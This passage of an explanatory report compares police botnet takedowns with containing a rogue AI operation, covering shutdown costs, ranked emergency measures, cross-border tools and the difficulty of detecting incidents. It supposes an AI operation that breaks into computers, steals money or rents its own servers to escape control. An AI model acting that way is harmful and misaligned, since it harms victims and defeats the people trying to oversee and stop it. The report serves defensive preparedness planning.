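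Police similarly contained Emotet's machines three months before they removed the malware. Sality's machines are contained but still infected, so somebody has to keep the sinkhole running. Containing an AI might mean keeping a data centre or part of the internet switched off, and each extra day would cost far more than running a sinkhole.

Gruetzemacher ranks measures by how drastic they are. Most botnet takedowns, even those involving many countries, would fall near the lowest class, which disrupts at most one facility. Gruetzemacher also calls for agreements, negotiated in advance, on shutting systems down in several countries at once. But the framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident and verify its cause, which the RAND participants found hardest.

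*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. For incidents that cross borders, Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that a United Nations office could develop protocols without waiting for a treaty.

Botnet investigators are much further along. They have Europol, Eurojust and European Investigation Orders for working across borders, and the Shadowserver Foundation's contacts at internet providers for reaching victims. They could use these against an AI operation that broke into computers or stole money. These tools would help less against an operation that paid for its servers, because a prosecutor might not yet have an offence to cite. Investigators would also depend on cooperation from countries that rarely help with botnets.

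Another weakness is that police have often needed months or years to prepare a takedown. A joint drill with cloud companies, police and prosecutors from several countries could show which steps take minutes and which take weeks.
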